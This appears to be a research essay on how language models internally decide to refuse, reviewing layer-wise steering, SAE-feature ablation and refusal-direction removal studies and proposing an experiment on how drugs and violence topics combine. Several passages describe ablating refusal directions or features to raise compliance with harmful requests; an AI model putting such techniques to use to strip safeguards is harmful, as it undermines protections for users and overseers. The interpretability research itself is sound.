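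*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that in Sarvam-30B, the refusal-related signal is largest in late layers but interventions work best in earlier ones. Sarvam-30B is a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers compared the model's refusals with its compliant responses.

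The two groups were furthest apart along the harm direction at layer 9, where the separation was still modest (Cohen's d of 0.95). Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups, so growth in the residual stream does not inflate it much. The length of the total difference between refused and answered responses kept growing, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18.

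The difference grew by a factor of about 6.2 over the first seven layers and 6.0 over the next seven. This is almost exactly steady exponential growth, which looks like a late surge on an ordinary graph. If the residual stream as a whole grew at a similar rate, the part related to refusal did not become more prominent. The researchers also note that activations at layer 18 are unusually large. These three figures give little reason to think that the model decides to refuse in its last layers.

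Steering suggests that the decision comes earlier. The researchers added the harm direction while the model wrote its answer to harmful requests that it would otherwise have complied with:

| Layer where they added the direction | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that became refusals | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

They conclude that the model's decision becomes fixed around layers 11 and 12. This is plausible, but they used the same steering strength at every layer. If the residual stream grows with depth, a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change in later layers, which could explain some of the decline.

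The model's refusals also seem to develop as it writes. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 while the model predicted a single token raised the log-probability of refusal words at that layer by 1.7. The increase shrank to 0.6 by layer 14 and disappeared by the output. Adding the direction for every new token did cause refusals. For a reasoning model like this one, a graph of layers at the last token of the prompt may miss much of the process that leads to refusal, because the text the model writes before answering can still change whether it refuses.

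Large contributions in the last layer can also cancel each other out. In Sarvam-30B, one estimate of the effect on refusal was +9.5 for the expert networks at layer 18 and −8.9 for attention at the same layer. A graph of either one alone would show a large jump, although together they add only 0.6.

In an informal forum experiment with seven small chat models, the author computed a refusal direction at every layer and compared the directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were very similar from the middle layers onwards, but removing a direction from about layers 8 to 11 stopped the most refusals. According to the author, this is because early layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers pass the result on. If so, similarity between layers shows where a signal is stable, which may be well after the model has computed it.

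This pattern did not hold in every model. In Qwen-1.8B, the directions became stable from about layer 14, and the most effective one came from layer 15. In Llama-3.2-1B, the direction kept changing from layer to layer, and no single direction worked well. Removing the best one made the model comply with only 21% of harmful requests, while removing four together raised this to 36%. In such a model, we may learn little about refusal as a whole from a jump in the projection onto one layer's direction.

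### Two circuits, or two detectors and one mechanism?

Khindkar and Povarova used layer depth to test whether Gemma-2-9B refuses harmful requests and questions about its own instructions through two separate circuits, or through two detectors that feed one mechanism. The same question applies to topics, because the model can add or OR its signals for drugs and violence only if some part of it receives both.

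The researchers ablated the 250 SAE features most associated with each category, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma's 42 layers. Another language model then rated Gemma's compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average rise in compliance when they ablated a category's own features, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

| Layer | Harmful requests | Questions about its instructions |
|---|---|---|
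| 9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |
| 31 | 0.75 (0.15 to 1.50) | 0.20 |

Khindkar and Povarova take the different patterns in the two columns as a sign of separate circuits. Removing the harmful-content features also raised compliance with questions about the model's instructions, by only 0.05 at layer 20 but by 0.65 at layer 31. They attribute the overlap at layer 31 to late layers producing the language of refusal.

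Each category has only 10 to 20 test prompts, which is too few to support much of this. With 20 prompts, a rise of 0.05 is one point on one prompt, and a rise of 0.20 is four points in total, which could all come from one prompt. At layer 20, the interval for questions about the model's instructions includes both zero and the 0.35 found at layer 9, so the data can't show that this effect stays level with depth, or even that it exists at layer 20.

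Removing the self-reference features at layer 20 had a stronger effect on a keyword test, which counted 100% of these questions as refused before the removal and 35% after. But the rating model still classed 40% of the answers as formal refusals, down from 65%, and 50% as deflections, up from 35%. The removal mainly changed Gemma's wording, as it mostly still declined, but more softly, and revealed little more.

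The near-zero effect on harmful requests at layer 9 has other possible explanations. The leading features there were about step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions, so removing them may have erased a general idea of instructions and left the representation of harm in place. The relevant information might also still have been at the words of the request, while the researchers chose features using activations at the end of the prompt. They took no measurements between layers 9 and 20, so the effect could have appeared gradually or at any point in between.

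At layer 31, the leading features concerned apologies and safety warnings. If both kinds of refusal depend on these, they share at least a final stage, which is roughly what we would expect if two detectors fed one mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova distinguish writing a refusal from deciding to refuse, but their experiment does not separate the two. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.28 at layer 12 to 0.39 at layer 20, a slight sign of convergence.

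A larger study with measurements at every layer could settle whether these two circuits are separate, but it would not show how topics combine. The researchers pooled drugs, weapons and other harms in one category, and the other category had no harmful topic. Even if Gemma has a separate circuit for questions about itself, drugs and violence could still be combined inside the circuit for harmful content.

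## How could feature probes test the hypothesis?

Feature probes could test the hypothesis on requests that vary two topics independently, provided that researchers also change those topics inside the model and measure what happens to refusal. The experiment set out here is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. It has five steps:

1. Write matched requests that cross two topics, drugs and violence, with harmful and benign intent.
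2. Train a probe for each topic and one for harmfulness at every layer.
3. Predict the refusal signal from the probe scores with a sum, a maximum and a soft OR, and compare the predictions on new requests.
4. Steer the model weakly along the two topic directions, alone and together.
5. Remove one topic at successive layers, to find where refusal stops depending on it.

The first three steps can show which rule best fits the refusal signal. The last two steps intervene on the model to test whether the topics cause refusal, because a good fit doesn't prove that they do.

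### Requests that cross two topics with intent

Each request would belong to a family of versions that differ only in topic and intent, for example:

| Intent | Neither topic | Drugs | Violence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: a scene for a novel about two brothers | They quarrel over an inheritance and one walks out | They quarrel over a heroin debt and one walks out | They quarrel over an inheritance and one breaks the other's arm | They quarrel over a heroin debt and one breaks the other's arm |
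| Harmful: a message that makes my brother hand something over | His inheritance, by lying to him | His heroin, by lying to him | His inheritance, by threatening to break his arm | His heroin, by threatening to break his arm |

The benign row tests whether topics alone affect the refusal signal. In every version in the harmful row, the user wants to take something from the brother, so the intent is harmful even without drugs or violence. That aim has to be mild, because a serious crime could trigger refusal by itself and hide the effect of adding drugs or violence. A threat is also worse than a lie, so adding violence makes the request more dangerous as well as changing its subject. This makes the row suitable for testing the revised hypothesis, that the model combines dangers rather than topics.

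Each topic also needs a faint version, such as a joint instead of heroin or a shove instead of a broken arm. With three levels of each topic and two kinds of intent, a family has 18 versions.

Crossing topic with intent keeps a topic probe from relying on the correlation between topic and harm. Suppose 90% of the drug requests in a dataset are harmful, but only 10% of the other requests are. A "drugs" probe could then be right 90% of the time by detecting harm instead of drugs.

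Existing datasets can supply questions to start from, but probably not finished prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has 19 harm categories, including separate ones for violence and drugs, though some categories overlap heavily. *BeaverTails* (2023) has 14 overlapping categories and puts drugs and weapons in the same one. Both datasets label each question together with its answer, so a "violence" label may describe a violent answer to a peaceful question. Researchers would have to relabel the questions and write most of the matched versions themselves.

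*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest precedent, a set of matched prompts covering 11 categories of harm, with 100 pairs in each. The two prompts in a pair have similar wording but differ in intent. One pair contrasts using a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund with filing one's own return, which keeps the subject the same. Another replaces growing illegal cannabis with growing heirloom tomatoes, which removes the drugs along with the harm. The proposed experiment would also need a harmless request about cannabis.

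Length also needs to be matched. In one test scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), response length alone predicted the safety label for Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, so a probe could have done very well without detecting anything about safety.

Finally, all 18 versions of a request should go into the same set, either training or test. If researchers split prompts at random, the sentence about the heroin debt may appear in both sets, and the probe may match the sentence it was trained on. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) follows this rule for pairs of questions about cause and effect.

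### What would a topic probe detect?

At each layer, the drugs probe would compute a score

d = w·x + b

where x is the activation and the researchers fit w and b so that d is high for requests about drugs. They would train it on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, with and without violence. The violence score v and the harmfulness score h would come from probes trained in the same way.

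Such probes are easy to train. The ten-category readout in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* had an average AUROC of 0.937 at block 22 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 blocks, with 0.943 for sexual content, 0.937 for controlled substances and 0.904 for violence. It already scored 0.903 at block 0, the first block, compared with 0.497 for shuffled labels.

The early score illustrates why a high AUROC doesn't show that the model has understood what the user wants to do with the drugs. The researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template and is the same for every request. Its vector should also be the same until attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The first block has only one round of attention, so the readout probably used little more than a blend of the words in the request.

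The shuffled-label control can't rule this out. It shows that the probe learned a real relationship rather than memorising noise, but the probe could still be detecting just the word "cocaine". The readout also used only harmful prompts, so its drugs score may reflect the subject, the harm or both. The researchers did not test whether any category affected refusal.

It would also help to test the probe on wording it was not trained on, for example by training it on heroin and cocaine and testing it on ketamine or "the white powder he sells". Another control is to train a classifier on the words alone and measure how much better the probe does. When Li and colleagues did this for harmful requests from a source their probes had not seen, the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.607 and the probes had 0.873 to 0.886. On a matched version of XSTest, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*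 (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.54 for a probe restricted to surface features, so its harm probe must have used something else.

#### Where to measure harm and refusal

The harmfulness probe should use the last token of the request, and the refusal signal should come from the last token of the template. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares harmfulness probes of the same kind, trained at both positions with the same labels. The probes were tested on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. Those at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6% of these requests as harmful, while those at the end of the template flagged 47% to 83%. A harmfulness probe at the end of the template therefore responds largely to the model's inclination to refuse.

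The end of the template is also a bad place to compare topic directions. OLMo-3 has only about 15 effective dimensions there, so unrelated directions overlap by chance, with a typical cosine of about 0.26 (1/√15). Reblitz-Richardson tested directions already known to represent moral content. They overlapped with the model's other moral directions by 0.40 to 0.47, below the chance benchmark of 0.557, so overlap could not be used to distinguish moral directions from arbitrary ones.

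#### Which label did the probe learn?

Yeo and colleagues compared a dense probe, trained on whole activations, with a sparse probe, trained on only the refusal features shared by all their harm categories. They trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The test also included harmful requests that had been reworded to look innocent and that the models had answered.

| Probe | Average accuracy | Plain requests | Reworded requests |
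|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, sparse | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama, dense | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama, sparse | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The researchers counted "harmless" as the correct answer for the reworded requests because the models had not refused them. The probes were therefore trained on labels for harm but tested on whether the model refused. Llama's dense probe correctly called 97% of the reworded requests harmful, so it scored only 0.03 on this test. The sparse probes were better at tracking refusal, although Llama's dense probe was better at detecting harm.

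In the proposed experiment, researchers should label each request as harmful or benign before running the model, then record separately whether the model refuses.

Li and colleagues' two probes can give very different scores for the same request. A request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence scored 0.998 on their harmful-request probe and 0.069 on their unsafe-response probe. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and Llama refused it.

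### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that detects drugs rather than the word "cocaine" may be detecting something that has no effect on refusal. Cao and colleagues give the clearest demonstration. They trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models, then applied them, without retraining, to 138 versions of these models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data, such as general instructions or maths problems. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

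At the end of the request, the frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. This included a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, so the information about harm was still present in a model that usually complied.

At the end of the template, the frozen probes kept 38% of their original separation in the typical model with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The researchers don't claim that this change caused the weaker refusals. A probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation there (to 58% and 72%), so fine-tuning seems to alter this token both in general and in ways linked to refusal.

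The near-perfect scores were also partly due to the choice of prompts. On requests from other sources, the probes' AUROC in the original models was 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary prompts, and lower against harmless prompts that looked harmful. The proposal should therefore include a test on another benchmark from the start.

A probe can score significantly better than chance by reading information the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) describes a direction in a small Qwen model that was meant to capture giving in to a user. Its probe score of 0.632 was clearly better than chance, but ablating the direction changed nothing. Ablation also had no effect in a second model, where the score was 0.710, but it reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points in a third, where the score was 0.778. Three models are too few to set a cutoff, but a probe that merely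 beats shuffled labels is a poor candidate for the later steps.

Comparing the results with the base model would be an easy additional check. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that harm was already readable in the base versions of 18 models and that chat training did not systematically make it more readable, but that the MLPs' contribution to refusal words rose in all 18. If the topic scores predict the projection on the refusal direction equally well in the base model, the relationship probably has little to do with refusal training.

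### Fitting the three rules

Step 3 uses the scores to predict r, the projection onto the refusal direction. Let x = w₁d and y = w₂v be the weighted topic scores. The candidates are

sum: r = b + x + y + w₃h

maximum: r = b + max(x, y) + w₃h

soft OR: r = b + x + y − xy/C + w₃h

where C is the highest level that the two topics can reach together. This soft OR is the probability formula rescaled so that its maximum is C instead of 1. As C grows, it approaches the sum. Researchers would fit the weights on some families of requests and compare the prediction errors on others. They should use the raw scores rather than the probabilities that many classifiers output, since probabilities can't exceed 1 and would add a ceiling of their own.

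Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intent is fixed and the mean projection is 0 with neither topic, 4 with drugs and 5 with violence. A faint reference to drugs gives 1 and a faint reference to violence gives 1.5.

| Rule | Prediction for both strong topics | Interaction contrast | Prediction for both faint topics | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | 5 | −4 | 1.5 | −1 |
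| Soft OR with a ceiling of 10 | 7 | −2 | 2.35 | −0.15 |
| Sum clipped at 7 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the measured mean for both strong topics is close to 9, the maximum is wrong. If it is close to 5, the plain sum is wrong, but this doesn't confirm the maximum, because a sum that saturates at 5 would give the same result. The faint pair can distinguish the two, since its mean should be 2.5 under the saturating sum and 1.5 under the maximum.

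Faint topics require more data because the differences are smaller. If the projection has a standard deviation of 3 within each condition and there are n independent requests per condition, the standard error of the contrast is 2 × 3/√n. With 100 requests per condition, it is 0.6, which is enough to tell −4 from 0 but not −1 from 0. With 400, it is 0.3. Matched versions should reduce the error somewhat because much of the variation between families cancels out. Even so, the soft OR's contrast of −0.15 would be too small to detect, so only tests with the strong topics could distinguish a soft OR from a plain sum.

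#### When topics act through harmfulness

If drugs and violence affect refusal only through a judgement of harm, w₁ and w₂ should fall towards zero once the formula includes h. In that case, researchers should fit the same three rules with h as the outcome, because the topics would combine there.

A small leftover weight on the drugs score wouldn't prove that the drugs feature triggers refusal directly, because the harmfulness probe measures the model's own signal imperfectly and the drugs score may capture some of what the probe missed. Steering could settle this better than regression.

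#### When to measure the refusal signal

The refusal direction should come from a layer before the model has settled on its wording. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tracked 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B through its layers. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at block 18, but in all 17 by block 23. A projection measured after that could level off merely because the apology is already certain.

Token position also matters in models that reason before answering. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that in six such models, the MLPs contributed little to refusal words during the reasoning but a great deal just before the first word of the answer.

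#### Normalisation

Rescaling can make the contrast negative when the model simply adds the topics, but the effect should be small. Suppose the activation has a length of 10 without either topic, and drugs add 4 and violence adds 5 in directions at right angles to it and to each other. Rescaling to a length of 10 reduces the drugs signal to 3.7 and the violence signal to 4.5 when each topic appears alone. When both appear, it reduces their total from 9 to 7.6. The contrast is then 7.6 − 3.7 − 4.5, or about −0.6, although nothing in the model implements an OR.

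This is much smaller than the −4 that a maximum predicts, and for the faint topics it shrinks to about −0.02. Researchers could measure the effect directly by replacing violence with a vivid but harmless topic, such as cooking. If cooking lowers the drugs signal as much as violence does, rescaling is the likely reason. They should also report r before and after the model's rescaling.

### Steering two topics together

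Step 4 adds a drugs direction, a violence direction or both to requests that mention neither topic. Each added direction should be weak, for the same reason that the faint topics are useful.

A researcher can't tell a second topic from a stronger push unless the experiment also includes a double dose of one topic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that steering towards drugs raises r by 1 and steering towards violence raises it by 1.2:

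| Steering | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1 | 1 |
| Violence | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Drugs, double strength | 2 | 2 |
| Drugs and violence | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Adding violence raises r about as much as a second dose of drugs under a sum, but by only 0.2 under a maximum. The second dose of drugs raises r to 2 under both rules, so it also shows that the signal had not reached a ceiling.

The two directions must not overlap, or steering along both would partly double the same push. Researchers can subtract the overlap from the violence direction:

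violence′ = violence − (violence · drugs) drugs

where drugs is a vector of length 1. They should do the same with the refusal direction at that layer. Otherwise, part of the push would raise r directly, even if the model never uses the topic.

#### The best probe may steer badly

It would be natural to steer along the probes from step 2, but the direction that detects a concept best may not change it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

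w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. With a small λ, the formula discounts directions in which members of the same group differ widely, which helps a probe classify. With a large λ, it becomes the plain difference in means.

For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The researchers held the side effect constant, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, because a direction could otherwise appear to steer well just by disturbing the model more.

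However, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a contrary result. In a test with conflicting instructions, the difference in means separated the cases best but steered poorly, scoring 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes. Neither kind of direction seems to be a safe default, so the proposal should include both for each topic.

A compromise is to restrict the probe to directions that strongly affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that this lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% while substantially improving steering, mainly in early and middle layers.

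#### What single topics have done

Park and colleagues have already done much of this step, one category at a time. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of their 11 categories, removed the part it shared with general harmfulness, and added the rest to harmless requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

Some of these leftover directions made the models judge harmless requests as harmful. The directions for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. The effects on refusal were less regular. In Qwen, the direction for hate, harassment and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of requests. The direction for illegal activity, a category that includes drugs, raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. A model can apparently judge a request more harmful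 without becoming much more likely to refuse it.

The researchers also added each leftover direction at a single layer and measured the effect on later layers. Most of the directions increased the activation's similarity to the general harmfulness direction more than random directions did, even though they started at right angles to it. This supports the idea that specific dangers contribute to a general judgement of harm. But some pairs, such as the cannabis and the tomatoes, also differed in topic, so the directions may contain ordinary subject matter as well as a specific kind of harm.

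Adding two of these directions at once would be a small extension of this work and would give the first direct comparison of a sum with an OR. The experiment should measure a projection rather than the cosine similarity that Park and colleagues used, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and so flattens as the signal grows.

### Removing a topic layer by layer

The last step is to look for the depth at which topics combine. Researchers would take requests only about drugs, remove the drugs direction from some layer onwards, and repeat this with progressively later starting layers. Removing it at just one layer isn't enough because later layers can add it back, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of its model.

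The results might look like this, with invented numbers and an original refusal signal of 4:

| Removal starts at layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining refusal signal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4 |

Removing the drugs feature at layer 14 or later makes little difference, so by then the model has finished using it for refusal. If topic features feed the trigger directly, the model finishes combining them at about that depth.

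But if there are intermediate steps, the topics may combine later. The model might turn "drugs" into "wants to make drugs" by layer 12, do the same for violence, and combine the two dangers only at layer 17. Removing the drugs feature at layer 14 would then have no effect, even though the model had not yet combined the dangers. Researchers can check this by repeating the procedure with the category-specific harm directions from Park and colleagues. If removing one of those directions at layer 14 still lowers refusal, the dangers are probably still separate there.

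Requests that contain both topics give a second test of the rule. In the first worked example, removing the drugs feature should lower r from 9 to 5 under a sum and leave it at 5 under a maximum. Removing the violence feature should leave r at 4 under either rule.

#### Self-repair

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to check whether self-repair is making a sum look like an OR. They studied how four chat models judge statements as true or false. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they moved it by measured amounts towards its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. Then they measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

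contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the signal is halfway between the two statements and −1 when it has been fully swapped. Of 81 later components, 68 responded to the dose in this way. In 52 of those, γ was negative, which means that the component normally works against the signal and its opposition fades as the signal does. The apparent repair may therefore be a weakening of this normal opposition. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases the researchers checked.

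Researchers could move the drugs feature's strength a quarter, half and all of the way towards its value in the matched request without drugs. If a counterweight is responsible, the refusal signal should fall in proportion to the change, but less steeply than it would without the counterweight. The counterweight wouldn't create a false interaction, because shrinking every effect by the same proportion leaves a contrast of zero at zero. If a backup takes over, or if violence is enough by itself under an OR, the signal should stay flat for at least part of the range. Drugs-only requests can distinguish these two explanations, because they contain no violence that could keep the trigger on.

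Interventions should keep features within their natural range. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond a full swap, so large interventions, such as multiplying a feature by −3, may be misleading about how the model normally works.

Both steering and removal experiments need random directions as a control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one test, but the behaviour under study remained. A change in wording alone is therefore not evidence that the drugs feature affects refusal.

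Steering and removal also need to agree, because the experiment is inconclusive if steering suggests a sum and removal suggests an OR. Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating causal effects in four model families. In every family, the three methods ranked the effects too inconsistently to meet the standard the researchers had set.

### Trying the method on a known rule

Before applying these steps to an ordinary chat model, researchers should check that the method gives the right answer for models whose rule they already know. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a convenient way to make such models by fine-tuning on 256 harmful requests. Answers included a refusal statement only if the request contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The other answers explained the problem without one. The models became less willing to answer harmless requests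 that contained the chosen word, while their treatment of other requests hardly changed.

Researchers could check probes, steering and removal on two models trained to follow known rules. One would be trained on an OR rule, refusing any request that contains "drug" or "kill". For the other, researchers would assign points to several cues and train the model to refuse only when the total is high enough, with no cue worth enough by itself. Either model might compute its rule internally in a less obvious way, since a network can produce the same refusals by different means. But if the methods can't distinguish these two models, a result on Llama or Gemma would be little evidence for either rule.
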